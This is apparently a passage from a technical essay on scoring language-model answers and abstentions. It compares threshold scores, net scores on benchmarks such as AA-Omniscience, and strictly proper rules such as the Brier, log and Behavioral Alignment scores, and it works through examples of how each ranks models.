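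Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so an evaluation with an open rubric is less realistic than one without a stated threshold. Leaving the threshold out could also test whether a model recognizes on its own that an error about elevator capacity is worse than an error about an acronym. A model could do well under open rubrics by following the stated rule and still guess freely whenever a prompt doesn't mention errors, so developers who care about both cases would need to test both.

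### What one threshold can show

Suppose an evaluator asks for a confidence q, then scores the answer under the threshold rule if q is above t and treats it as an abstention otherwise. At t = 0.5, confidences of 0.6 and 0.9 both count as answering, so they earn the same score whether the answer is right or wrong. An honest report always leads to the better choice, but so does any other report on the same side of t. The rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper, like the earlier example of a score that checks only which side of 50% a report falls on.

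A threshold score at a single t can detect only confidence errors that put the model on the wrong side of that t. A model that is right 60% of the time but 95% confident should answer at t = 0.5, and it does. At t = 0.75 it should abstain, but it still answers and scores an average of 0.6 points per question lower than if it had abstained.

A wrong decision about whether to answer loses, on average, the distance between p and t divided by 1 − t. Mistakes near the threshold therefore lose few points. At t = 0.5, answering with a 45% chance of being right loses only 0.1 points on average. Farther from the threshold, when the penalty for wrong answers is high, overconfidence can lose many more points than excessive caution. At t = 0.9, answering with no chance of being right loses 9 points, while abstaining when the answer was certain to be right loses 1.

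If a model answers a fraction A of the questions and gets a fraction a of those right, its average score is A(a − t)/(1 − t), which is positive only if a is greater than t. In OpenAI's 2025 SimpleQA figures, GPT-5-mini answered 48 of every 100 questions and got 22 of those right, or 46%. At t = 0.5, it scores −4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51, both lower than the 0 that a program would score by always printing "I don't know".

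Very different models can also have the same score. A model that answers every question and gets 60% right scores 20 points per hundred questions at t = 0.5. So does one that answers only a fifth of the questions and gets all of them right. A user who wants broad coverage and one who can't tolerate errors would choose differently between them, so evaluators should publish the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions next to the score. Readers can then calculate scores at other penalties, though these will not show how the model would have behaved if the prompt had stated those penalties.

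### Sampling noise at high thresholds

Large penalties make scores noisy. At t = 0.9, an answer with p = 0.95 earns 1 point 95% of the time and loses 9 points the other 5%. The average score is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. Since the two outcomes are 10 points apart, the standard deviation is 10 × √(0.95 × 0.05), or about 2.2. In general, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p))/(1 − t). The next table gives the figures for a model that answers 100 independent questions, each with p = 0.95. The standard error is the typical chance error in the average score.

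| Threshold | Expected score | Standard deviation per answer | Standard error over 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 2.18 | 0.22 |

At t = 0.9, a handful of errors can determine whether the model looks excellent or barely better than one that always abstains. The model will make five errors on average, and each additional error lowers its average score by 0.1. About one time in four, it will make either two or fewer errors, for a score of at least 0.8, or eight or more, for a score of at most 0.2.

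Giving credit for abstention instead of penalizing errors doesn't solve this. The standard deviation then stays at 0.22 for every threshold, but the expected gain from answering instead of abstaining shrinks from 0.45 at t = 0.5 to 0.05 at t = 0.9. It takes about 76 questions at t = 0.9 for that gain to reach twice its standard error, but only a few at t = 0.5.

A larger set of questions reduces the standard error. With the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, the standard error in the last row would fall to 0.03. Comparing two models on the same questions also helps, because some of the luck in the choice of questions then affects both. Kalai and colleagues used a paired test of this kind and averaged two responses per question for their baseline. With only a few hundred questions, small differences at t = 0.9 may be due to chance.

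### The net score in Anthropic's system cards

The best-known threshold scores use a fixed penalty of 1. In the system cards it publishes for new models, Anthropic reports a "net score", which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Uncertain responses count as zero, so the implied threshold is 50%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes three factual benchmarks that Anthropic scored this way, without giving the models web search or other tools.

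One of them, 100Q-Hard, is an internal set of difficult human-written questions. Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong and a net score of 33.1. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly. Mythos Preview was right on 69% of the questions it answered, so its score would be positive at t = 0.5 but negative at t = 0.75 if it gave the same answers at both thresholds.

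Kalai and colleagues use the net score as an example of a rule that evaluators could add to their prompts, which suggests that models don't normally see it. A model that hasn't been told the rule has to use its own threshold. If its developer has trained it to answer only when it is at least 90% sure, it will abstain on questions where it has an 80% chance of being right and lose an average of 0.6 points on each, even though abstaining may be sensible for a medical assistant. A low net score can therefore come from poor knowledge, poor judgement about what the model knows, or a developer's deliberate choice of a threshold other than 50%.

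### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) also reports a net score, the AA-Omniscience index, on a scale from −100 to 100. A grading model can mark an answer as partially correct, which scores zero, if the answer is accurate but at the wrong level of detail. Answering therefore raises the expected score when a correct verdict is more likely than an incorrect one. This is the same as a 50% threshold only when the answer cannot be marked partially correct.

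The original benchmark's prompt instructed models to be clear if they did not know the answer or needed more context, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The rubric is only partly open, since the prompt states that errors are worse than abstentions but not how much worse. A model could follow this instruction by answering only when nearly certain, or by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

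At launch, three of the 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. A model that always abstained would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to 0.5, which would lower the threshold to one third. That would reverse the order of some models. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got 39% of the questions right and about 49% wrong, for an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but about 22% wrong, for about −6. With a penalty of 0.5, GPT-5 would have scored about 14 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 5.

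Both rankings are valid because the two penalties describe users with different tolerance for errors. The always-abstaining model's success also doesn't seem to be a good reason to change the penalty. Most of the tested models gave more wrong answers than right ones, so a user for whom the 50% threshold is appropriate would have been better off without their answers.

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, calls the index a net score and leaves out questions that had become too easy to separate models. On its November 2026 page, Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Removing the easier questions lowered most scores, so these figures are not comparable with those from September.

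Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's published hallucination rate of 11% implies that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. If their answers stayed the same, Fable 5.1 would score higher than Carbon at thresholds below about one third and lower at thresholds above that. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it isn't in the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. At a 50% threshold, its low hallucination rate did not make up for giving fewer correct answers.

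The gap between second and third place is small enough for chance to matter. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times on the original questions and found a standard deviation below 0.005. That is presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, which would make it less than half a point on the published scale. The repeats measure how much a score varies on the same questions, but not how much it depends on which questions the test contains. With the 3,000 questions in version 1.1, the error from the choice of questions is about 1.1 points for Carbon and 1.5 for Fable 5.1. Carbon's lead is much larger than this error, but the two-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 may not be. A question-by-question comparison could settle whether that gap is due to chance.

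Artificial Analysis's broader ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, does not use the net score. Version 5.0.1 gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. This combination has no single confidence threshold, because the hallucination rate divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions, and that total differs between models. For a model with Carbon's results, replacing an abstention with an answer raises the combined score only if the answer has more than about a 58% chance of being right. For a model with Fable 5.1's results, even an answer certain to be correct would add almost nothing, because removing an abstention from the denominator raises the hallucination rate enough to roughly cancel the gain in accuracy.

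## Why a proper scoring rule is an average over thresholds

Scoring at a single threshold penalizes an inaccurate confidence figure only when the error moves the figure across that threshold. If the evaluator scores the same figure at every threshold between 0 and 1 and averages the results, every error worsens the expected score, so the average is a strictly proper scoring rule. Weighting the thresholds equally gives the Brier score. Other weightings give the log score and, with minor exceptions, every other proper rule.

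### From threshold scores to the joint score

Suppose the model gives an answer and states a confidence q. The evaluator then applies a fixed rule that counts the answer at every threshold t below q and treats it as an abstention at every threshold above q. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of filter. An open model, Qwen3-14B, writes an answer, estimates the probability that it is correct, and shows it only if the estimate is above the threshold.

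Multiplying the three values of the threshold score (1, 0 and −t/(1−t)) by 1 − t gives

- 1 − t for a correct answer,
- 0 for an abstention,
- −t for a wrong answer.

The break-even point is still p = t, but an error now loses at most 1 point. In this version, which Terven and colleagues use, a correct answer at t = 0.85 earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t.

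The next step is to average over t, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Thresholds above q contribute nothing, because the answer counts as an abstention there. A correct answer therefore gets the integral of 1 − t from 0 to q, which is q − q²/2, and a wrong one gets the integral of −t, which is −q²/2. Doubling both gives

2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one.

The joint score is 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q² for a correct answer and 0 − q² = −q² for a wrong one, which is the same as the average over thresholds in both cases.

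For example, suppose a model has 80% confidence in its answer and there are ten evenly spaced thresholds, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The model answers at the eight thresholds below 0.8. A correct answer scores 0.95 at the first threshold, 0.85 at the second and so on down to 0.25 at the eighth, for a total of 4.8. Dividing by ten and doubling gives 0.96, which equals the joint score of 1 − 0.2². A wrong answer loses a total of 3.2 at the same eight thresholds, and the same scaling gives −0.64, which equals the joint score of −0.8².

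The factor of 2 only sets the scale. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) makes a similar calculation for forecasts in general and includes this factor in the loss at each threshold.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived the result for language models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first released in 2025. Their training reward starts from scores of 1 for a correct answer, 2t − 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 2t − 1 from all three leaves 2(1 − t), 0 and −2t, which are twice the rescaled scores. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on what the model does, and it averages to zero over evenly spread thresholds, so their reward is also exactly the joint score.

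### What a wrong confidence costs

The averaging also shows where the Brier score's (q − p)² term comes from. At threshold t, answering has an expected score of p − t, so the best policy is to answer at every threshold below p and abstain at every threshold above it. Stating q = p makes the fixed rule follow this policy. Any other q leads to a wrong decision at exactly the thresholds between p and q.

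Suppose the model is right 60% of the time but states 90% confidence. At thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, it answers when abstaining would be better. The expected loss rises from zero at 0.6 to 0.3 at 0.9, so it averages 0.15 over a range of width 0.3, for a total of 0.045. Twice this total is 0.09, which equals (0.9 − 0.6)². If the model states 30% instead, it abstains at thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6, where answering would be better, and its doubled loss is also 0.09.

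Counting regret instead of reward gives the Brier score without the 1 or 0 for correctness. Regret is the number of points lost compared with the best decision in hindsight. If the answer is correct, it should have counted at every threshold, so the regret is 1 − t at each threshold above q. If it is wrong, the regret is t at each threshold below q. Averaging over the thresholds and doubling gives (1 − q)² for a correct answer and q² for a wrong one. For a given answer, the reward is highest and the regret lowest at the same q, because the two add up to the best score possible in hindsight, which doesn't depend on q.

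### Other weights and the log score

Nothing requires the evaluator to weight all thresholds equally. Suppose threshold t has weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at t = 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 and 0.9, and about 101 at 0.01 and 0.99. For a correct answer, the regret of 1 − t times this weight is 1/t, and adding that up from q to 1 gives −ln q. For a wrong answer, t times the weight is 1/(1 − t), and adding that up from 0 to q gives −ln(1 − q). These are the two losses of the log score. (The weights add up to infinity, so this is strictly a weighted sum and not an average.)

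*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of combining probability forecasts, checks the log version numerically. In a betting game, a simple average of the forecasts fell short of an ideal forecaster by 0.0891 bits per round. The weighted sum of the losses at each threshold was also 0.0891 bits.

The log weighting works for regret but not for reward. As a reward, a correct answer earns 1/t at every threshold t from 0 up to q, and the total is infinite for any q above zero. This is because thresholds near 0 have enormous weight, and a correct answer earns almost a full point before weighting at each of them. Regret avoids this problem because a correct answer that counts at those thresholds has no regret there.

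Wu, Liu and colleagues needed a finite reward, so they used only thresholds between a small number ε and 1 − ε. A correct answer at confidence q then earns ln(q/ε) and a wrong one ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)), both divided by ln((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.01, an answer at 80% confidence earns 0.95 if correct and loses 0.35 if wrong. At 99% confidence, it earns or loses 1 point.

The truncation has the same drawback as capping the log score because, with ε = 0.01, every report from 99% to 100% gets the same reward. The paper describes its averaged rewards as strictly proper if every threshold has positive density, but the truncated version doesn't meet that condition at the two ends.

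### The Behavioral Alignment Score

An evaluator could also skip the rescaling and average the original threshold score, with its penalty of t/(1−t), evenly over t. A correct answer earns 1 point at each threshold below q, so it gets q. A wrong answer loses the integral of t/(1 − t) from 0 to q. Since t/(1 − t) equals 1/(1 − t) − 1, the integral is −ln(1 − q) − q, and the score is

q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

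This is the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposed as a measure of how well a model's confidence supports answer-or-abstain decisions. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1. A model that assigns 0% confidence to every answer scores 0, and a single wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the average minus infinity.

The expected score is q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is (p − q)/(1 − q), which is positive when q < p and negative when q > p, so the expected score is highest only at q = p. BAS is therefore strictly proper, as Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues prove.

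Undoing the rescaling divides each score by 1 − t, so BAS amounts to averaging the rescaled scores with weight 1/(1 − t). That weight is 1 at t = 0, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. The table compares it with the weights of other rules. Each row is scaled so that the weight at t = 0.5 is 1, because only the relative weights affect what a rule rewards. The spherical score is another strictly proper rule, and its weights come from *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017).

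| Rule | t = 0.01 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, joint score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log score | 25 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 | 25 |
| Spherical score | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| BAS | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1 | 5 | 50 |

Of these rules, only BAS weights the two ends of the threshold range unequally. Overconfidence causes wrong decisions at thresholds above p, and underconfidence causes them at thresholds below p. BAS gives more weight to the higher thresholds, so it penalizes overconfidence more. If p is 0.5, stating 90% lowers the expected BAS by 0.40, while stating 10% lowers it by 0.11. Either report worsens the expected Brier score by 0.16 and the expected log score by 0.51.

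This can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both are right half the time, but one always gives 85% confidence and the other always gives 10%. The joint score is higher for the overconfident model, 0.13 to 0.09, because 85% is closer to the true rate of 50%. The log score also ranks the overconfident model higher. BAS ranks the underconfident model higher, 0.05 to −0.10.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues describe the log score as treating overconfidence and underconfidence symmetrically. It does in the sense that a wrong answer at 99% has the same loss as a correct answer at 1%. But errors of the same size can have different expected losses. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, reporting 90% has a higher expected loss than reporting 30%.

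The paper's comparison table is also wrong to list BAS as the only one of six metrics with a decision-theoretic derivation. The Brier score and the log score, which it lists as having none, both follow from the same answer-or-abstain decisions with different weights. The paper's appendix is enough to show this for the Brier score, because it allows any positive weighting w(t) of the unscaled threshold score, and choosing w(t) = 2(1 − t) turns BAS into the joint score. BAS is better described as another member of this family, for evaluators who want high thresholds to count most.

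The appendix also shows how much a single confident error can lower a score. Two hypothetical models each give two correct and two wrong answers, and each model's stated confidence is on average 0.30 away from the outcome. One scores 0.32 on BAS and the other −0.45, because the second model gave one of its wrong answers with 99% confidence. The two models have the same average distance between confidence and outcome, which is the improper score that rewards a model for reporting 0% or 100%, although Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues present this as equal calibration error.

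The same sensitivity affects real results. On SimpleQA, all twelve models that Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues tested had a negative BAS, so each would have scored higher by stating 0% every time. On AIME mathematics problems, GPT-4o had 11.7% accuracy and a BAS of −5.06, so its wrong answers must have lost about as much on average as a wrong answer stated at 99.9%. A score this low probably depends heavily on how the evaluators handled reports of 100%, which the formula excludes, so small differences between very overconfident models mean little.

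### Schervish's theorem

The general result behind these examples comes from Mark Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), which introduced a method of comparing forecasters that includes every proper scoring rule, and every simple choice between two actions, as special cases. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the representation to 1966 work by Shuford and colleagues, which Schervish generalized.

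Averaging the regret over thresholds t, with any non-negative weights w(t), gives a proper scoring rule. Conversely, every proper scoring rule for a right-or-wrong outcome has this form, apart from technical exceptions such as rules with infinite losses at probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

The curve H from the earlier construction of proper rules makes the converse plausible. H(p), the expected loss of an honest report, bends downwards. The loss for a wrong answer is H(q) − qH′(q), which has slope −qH″(q) in q, where H″ is the rate at which the slope of H changes. The loss for a correct answer has slope (1 − q)H″(q). Raising q slightly past a threshold t therefore adds t × (−H″(t)) to the loss if the answer is wrong and removes (1 − t) × (−H″(t)) if it is correct. These are the changes in regret when the answer starts to count at threshold t, multiplied by the weight −H″(t). The weight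 is 2 everywhere for the Brier score and 1/(t(1 − t)) for the log score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out the same link between Schervish's weights and Savage's curves.

Levinstein gives the weights a practical meaning. He imagines someone who should take an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 40%. A score based on that decision alone gives forecasts of 41% and 99% the same score. Someone who doesn't yet know which decisions will depend on the forecast can average over all thresholds, weighting each by how likely it is to come up and how much is at stake when it does. BAS and the joint score both treat every threshold as equally likely, but they differ in the stakes. A correct answer is worth 1 point at every threshold t under BAS, but 1 − t under the joint score before the doubling.

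### When the average is strictly proper

Stating q when the true probability is p raises the expected loss by the weighted total of the distances between t and p, over the thresholds t between p and q. If those thresholds have no weight, the misreport doesn't raise the expected loss. A rule is therefore strictly proper only if every interval of thresholds, however short, has some weight. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, restate the 1989 theorem with this condition. They also prove that if another report q does as well as the honest report p, both losses are constant between p and q.

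A single threshold fails the condition. Using a few thresholds narrows the ranges within which different estimates score the same, but doesn't eliminate them. Terven and colleagues average their main results over t = 0.65 and t = 0.85, so an answer with an estimated probability of 66% scores the same as one with 84%. That is reasonable for their purpose of comparing decisions at those thresholds, and they report a separate Brier score to assess the estimates. Kalai and colleagues' penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 leave a similar range between 75% and 90%.

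The size of the weight affects how strongly a rule discourages a particular error, but not whether the rule is strictly proper. An evaluator could put 99% of the weight on t = 0.9 and spread the remaining 1% evenly, and the rule would still be strictly proper. But at p = 0.6, stating 60% instead of 80% would improve the expected score so little that sampling noise would hide the difference in most evaluations.

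### Who applies the cutoff

One difference between strictly proper scoring and threshold scoring is therefore how they weight the thresholds. A threshold score puts all the weight on one or a few values of t, while a strictly proper rule spreads it over the whole range.

The two methods also differ in what applies the cutoff. With a strictly proper rule, the model gives its confidence q once, and the formula uses q to determine whether the model counts as answering or abstaining at every threshold. With an open rubric, the prompt includes a threshold t and the model chooses whether to answer, so the evaluator has to run the question again for each threshold. The two methods agree on average only if the model gives the same answer each time and its choices match its stated confidence.

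A model's decisions to answer or abstain need not match its stated confidence. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence, but answers every question whatever threshold the prompt states. Its stated confidence gets an expected joint score of 0.36, the best possible at p = 0.6. Its decisions, scored on the same scale at evenly spread thresholds, get only 0.20. The small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues studied had the opposite problem: they often abstained after stating 90% confidence or more. An evaluator who sees only the stated confidence q would miss both problems.

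*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that Schervish's representation also assumes the people who use the answers set their thresholds optimally for the harms and benefits involved. If an error does a clinic nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the right cutoff is 90% confidence. If the clinic instead acts on every answer above 70%, a good average score doesn't describe its results.

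Wu, Liu and colleagues tried both arrangements in training. They first stated a random threshold in each prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. When its refusals barely responded to the threshold, they asked the model for its confidence instead and did the averaging over thresholds themselves. The two attempts also weighted the thresholds differently, which makes them harder to compare. The first used the full penalty of t/(1−t) with t drawn evenly from 0 to 1, so a model that followed the stated thresholds would have earned BAS as its average reward. The second used the joint score or the truncated log reward, neither of which has BAS's extra weight on high thresholds. A model that ignored the threshold and always answered faced an infinite expected penalty for a wrong answer under the first arrangement, while no answer could lose more than 1 point under the second.

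## What each method assumes about the decision that follows

The penalty in a threshold score and the weights in a proper scoring rule both reflect assumptions about how someone will use the model's answer. The choice of method for an evaluation therefore depends on who will act on the answers and what they could lose.

### The assumptions one by one

Threshold scoring assumes that the evaluator knows how bad an error is. For example, a penalty of 3 means that one wrong answer cancels out three right ones. A strictly proper rule assumes that the severity of an error is still unknown, and its weights represent how that severity varies among the people who will use the answers.

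An ordinary threshold score assumes that a wrong answer is equally harmful on every question. Proper scoring makes a similar assumption, because it normally applies the same weights to every question. It therefore treats the harm from a wrongly expanded acronym and the harm from a wrong drug dose as if they came from the same distribution.

A threshold score allows only two choices, answering and abstaining. Someone given a stated confidence can also, for example, look the answer up or ask a colleague. Proper scoring can account for these other options. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) restates the well-known result that a score is proper exactly when it measures the loss of some decision-maker who picks the best option for the stated probabilities, with any number of options available.

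Threshold scoring assumes that the model decides whether to answer, so the model has to know the threshold and act on it. But raising the stated threshold barely changed how often the open models tested in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) abstained. Proper scoring leaves the decision to a reader or a program, which must treat the model's confidence score as a probability and choose a cutoff that fits its own costs, according to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025). Flores and colleagues also assume that positive cases are as common in use as they were in testing. For a language model, that roughly means that users' questions are as hard as the test questions, which threshold scoring also assumes.

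### Two models that change places

Suppose Model A is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, while Model B is right 70% of the time on every question. On each question, both models state their exact probability of being right, p. Under a threshold score, they answer only when p is above the threshold t.

A gets 52.5% of the questions right and B gets 70%. An honest report of p has an average joint score of 2p × p − p² = p², so A scores (0.95² + 0.10²)/2 = 0.456 and B scores 0.70² = 0.49. The average Brier loss of an honest report is p(1 − p), which is (0.0475 + 0.09)/2 = 0.069 for A and 0.21 for B.

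| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (t = 0) | 0.525 | 0.70 | B |
| Joint score | 0.456 | 0.49 | B |
| Brier loss (lower is better) | 0.069 | 0.21 | A |
| Threshold score, t = 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.60 | B |
| Threshold score, t = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | A |
| Threshold score, t = 0.75 | 0.40 | 0 | A |
| Threshold score, t = 0.9 | 0.25 | 0 | A |

For thresholds between 0.10 and 0.70, A answers only the half of the questions it does well on and scores 0.5 × (0.95 − t)/(1 − t), while B answers everything and scores (0.70 − t)/(1 − t). The two scores are equal when 0.475 − 0.5t = 0.70 − t, which gives t = 0.45. Above that threshold A scores higher, until both models abstain on everything at t = 0.95.

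A is therefore better than B over slightly more of the range, but B has the better joint score because its leads are larger. On the p − t scale, where the joint score weights thresholds evenly, B leads by 0.175 at the lowest thresholds, and A never leads by more than 0.125. Over the whole range, B's leads add up to 0.048 and A's to 0.031. B's lead on the joint score is twice the difference, or 0.034.

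A has the lower Brier loss because this loss compares each model only with the best use of that model's own answers. A loses little on the half it cannot answer because it correctly assigns those answers a low probability of being right.

All of these rankings are valid. B is the better choice for someone who wants suggestions and loses nothing from a bad one. A is the better choice for someone who is harmed by an error as much as they are helped by a correct answer, as long as something keeps A's bad half from being used.

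### When the user can check the answer

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A user can run a short program or substitute a solution back into an equation. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, an error loses 9, and a check that always reveals whether the answer is right uses up 0.1 points. The user discards any answer that fails the check, so checking is worth p − 0.1 on average, where p is the probability that the answer is right. Checking is better than ignoring the answer when p is above 10%, and better than trusting it unchecked when 9(1 − p) is more than 0.1, or p is below about 98.9%.

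A penalty of 9 gives t = 0.9, so a threshold score with that penalty rewards the model for withholding any answer in which it is less than 90% confident. This user would have wanted to see most of those answers. Without checking, the user gets 0.25 points per question from Model A and none from Model B. With checking, the user gets 0.425 from A and 0.60 from B, so an easy check reverses the ranking.

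A stated confidence suits this user better, because they can use the same number to decide whether to ignore, check or trust an answer. The evaluator can represent the user's decision with a proper scoring rule that puts all its weight on two thresholds, 10% and 98.9%.

Checks can also be expensive or wrong. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) deals with a choice among several verifiers that differ in cost and reliability, plus an oracle that is always right but costs the most. The aim is to pick one for each answer while keeping wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers below set limits. In the arithmetic above, even a perfect check is never the best choice once it takes t or more points off the score, which leaves the user with the two choices that threshold scoring assumes.

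### Errors of unequal harm

Suppose half the questions ask about acronyms, where an error loses 1 point, and half ask about elevator weight limits, where an error loses 9. A model is right 80% of the time on both. It should answer the acronym questions, which earn it 0.6 points each on average, and abstain on the elevator questions. Its average over the whole set is then 0.3 points per question.

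No single penalty leads it to do this. If the penalty is set to 1 for every question, the model answers everything, and its elevator answers lose an average of 1 point each at their actual penalty, which brings the overall average down to −0.2. If the penalty is set to the average of 5, the threshold is 83%, so the model always abstains and scores 0.

The obvious fix is to give each question its own penalty. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 15,000 questions. Language models judged four questions at a time, picking the one where a failure would have the most serious consequences and the one where it would have the least serious. A statistical model then turned these choices into an error penalty L for each question.

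Lei and colleagues also charge for refusing a question that has an answer, because the user then has to look for help elsewhere. If a correct answer earns 1 and an unnecessary refusal loses C, answering is the better choice when p − (1 − p)L is at least −C, or

p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L).

With a loss of L = 9 for a wrong answer, the threshold is 90% if refusing carries no loss and 70% at the default loss of C = 2. At that default, the model should always answer if L is 2 or less. An evaluator who prefers the ordinary threshold score can create the same incentive on any one answerable question by lowering t, as long as C is less than L. But the evaluator still has to account for the loss from refusing when setting the penalty for wrong answers, because a penalty based only on errors will be too high.

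Across 20 models, higher accuracy on answerable questions did not reliably bring a higher score on the summary measure, which runs from 0 for the worst possible system to 1 for the best. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy, at 75%, but scored 0.730, slightly less than GPT-5, which scored 0.735 with 61% accuracy. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest score, 0.823, with 62% accuracy.

These results are limited evidence about weighing harm. Half the benchmark's questions are ones a model should refuse, for example because they lack necessary information or rest on a false premise. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 92% of those and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 62%, so much of the difference between the models could come from recognizing unanswerable questions.

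The costs are uncertain as well. On 1,500 of the questions, severity rankings by 25 people and by the language models had a correlation of 0.71, which Lei and colleagues call clear but imperfect agreement. The order of the models was fairly stable for values of C from 0.5 to 4 but changed substantially at 16 and above.

When a model states its confidence, the evaluator doesn't need to decide for the reader how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If the model reports 80% confidence, a person asking about an acronym can accept the answer, and a building manager asking about an elevator can reject it. But a model that is overconfident only about elevators can get the same average Brier score as one that is equally overconfident only about acronyms. An evaluator who cares about the difference has to give the two groups of questions different weights or report a score for each.

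### A reader who cannot use a percentage

Model A beats Model B at t = 0.5 only if someone withholds the answers A gives 10% confidence. A reader who ignores the percentages and acts on every answer gets 0.525 − 0.475 = 0.05 points per question from A and 0.40 from B. If A withholds those answers itself, the same reader gets 0.45 from A. For such a reader, a threshold score measures the model's value better than a score for percentages the reader never uses.

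Readers may also use the percentage but pick the wrong cutoff. If an error loses 9 points, a reader who accepts every answer above 60% loses an average of 2 points on each of B's answers. The same cutoff does no harm with A because none of its answers has a stated confidence between 10% and 95%.

A model could instead express uncertainty in words, such as "I would guess". Kalai and colleagues say that their division of responses into correct, wrong and abstaining is deliberately simple, and that adapting evaluations to such phrases would be desirable. A threshold score that treats a hedged response as an answer gives no credit for the hedge, and someone must convert the phrase into a probability before a Brier score can be computed.

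Programs can use confidence percentages better than people can, because programs can apply a cutoff exactly. A company with a large set of graded answers can find the best cutoff by testing different ones, so it doesn't need the model to be calibrated.

### Whether the weights are arbitrary

When a score weights all thresholds evenly, its ranking of models still depends on the units used for the stakes. The joint score and the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) of Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues both use even weights, but they set different stakes at each threshold. Model A beats Model B by 0.403 to 0.339 on BAS but scores lower than Model B on the joint score. Evaluators therefore need to specify the stakes as well as the weights to determine the ranking.

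The units reflect different assumptions about how users differ. Under BAS, all users gain the same from a correct answer but differ in how much an error hurts them. Under the joint score, acting on an answer brings a loss of t whether it is right or wrong, and a right answer brings a benefit of 1, so users differ in how much they lose by acting. Flores and colleagues argue for the second assumption in prostate cancer screening. Patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are, and those who are treated risk the side effects whether or not they needed the treatment. For factual questions, BAS often seems more natural, since the burden of using a correct date is about the same for everyone.

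In a 2017 paper discussed by Flores and colleagues, Assel and colleagues argued that the Brier score gives weight to thresholds that no clinician would consider. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) generalizes the argument, using weather forecasts. Anyone who chooses a proper score implicitly accepts how it weights different errors, and it may underweight the part of the forecast that a particular decision needs.

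Flores and colleagues reply that the evaluator can average over only the plausible thresholds, from a to b. To do this, the evaluator raises every stated probability below a to a, lowers every one above b to b, and takes the Brier score. The evaluator then subtracts the loss that a perfect forecast would have after the same adjustment and divides the result by b − a.

One test of this used predictions of breast cancer risk. Guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a certain risk, but they disagree on whether the cutoff should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A model tuned to a 2% cutoff had a Brier score of 0.0415, worse than the 0.0263 of the three alternatives. For cutoffs between 1.66% and 3%, however, its loss was 0.000545, compared with 0.000662 for the alternatives, so it was the best of the four for the decision doctors face.

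The restricted score is proper but not strictly proper. In the breast cancer example, it treats a stated risk of 5% the same as one of 50%, because both are above every cutoff in the range. This is acceptable if the range is right. Which of Models A and B scores higher also depends on the range. When answering is worth p − t, A scores 0.125 and B scores 0.05 for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, but A scores 0.355 and B scores 0.45 for thresholds from 0 to 0.5.

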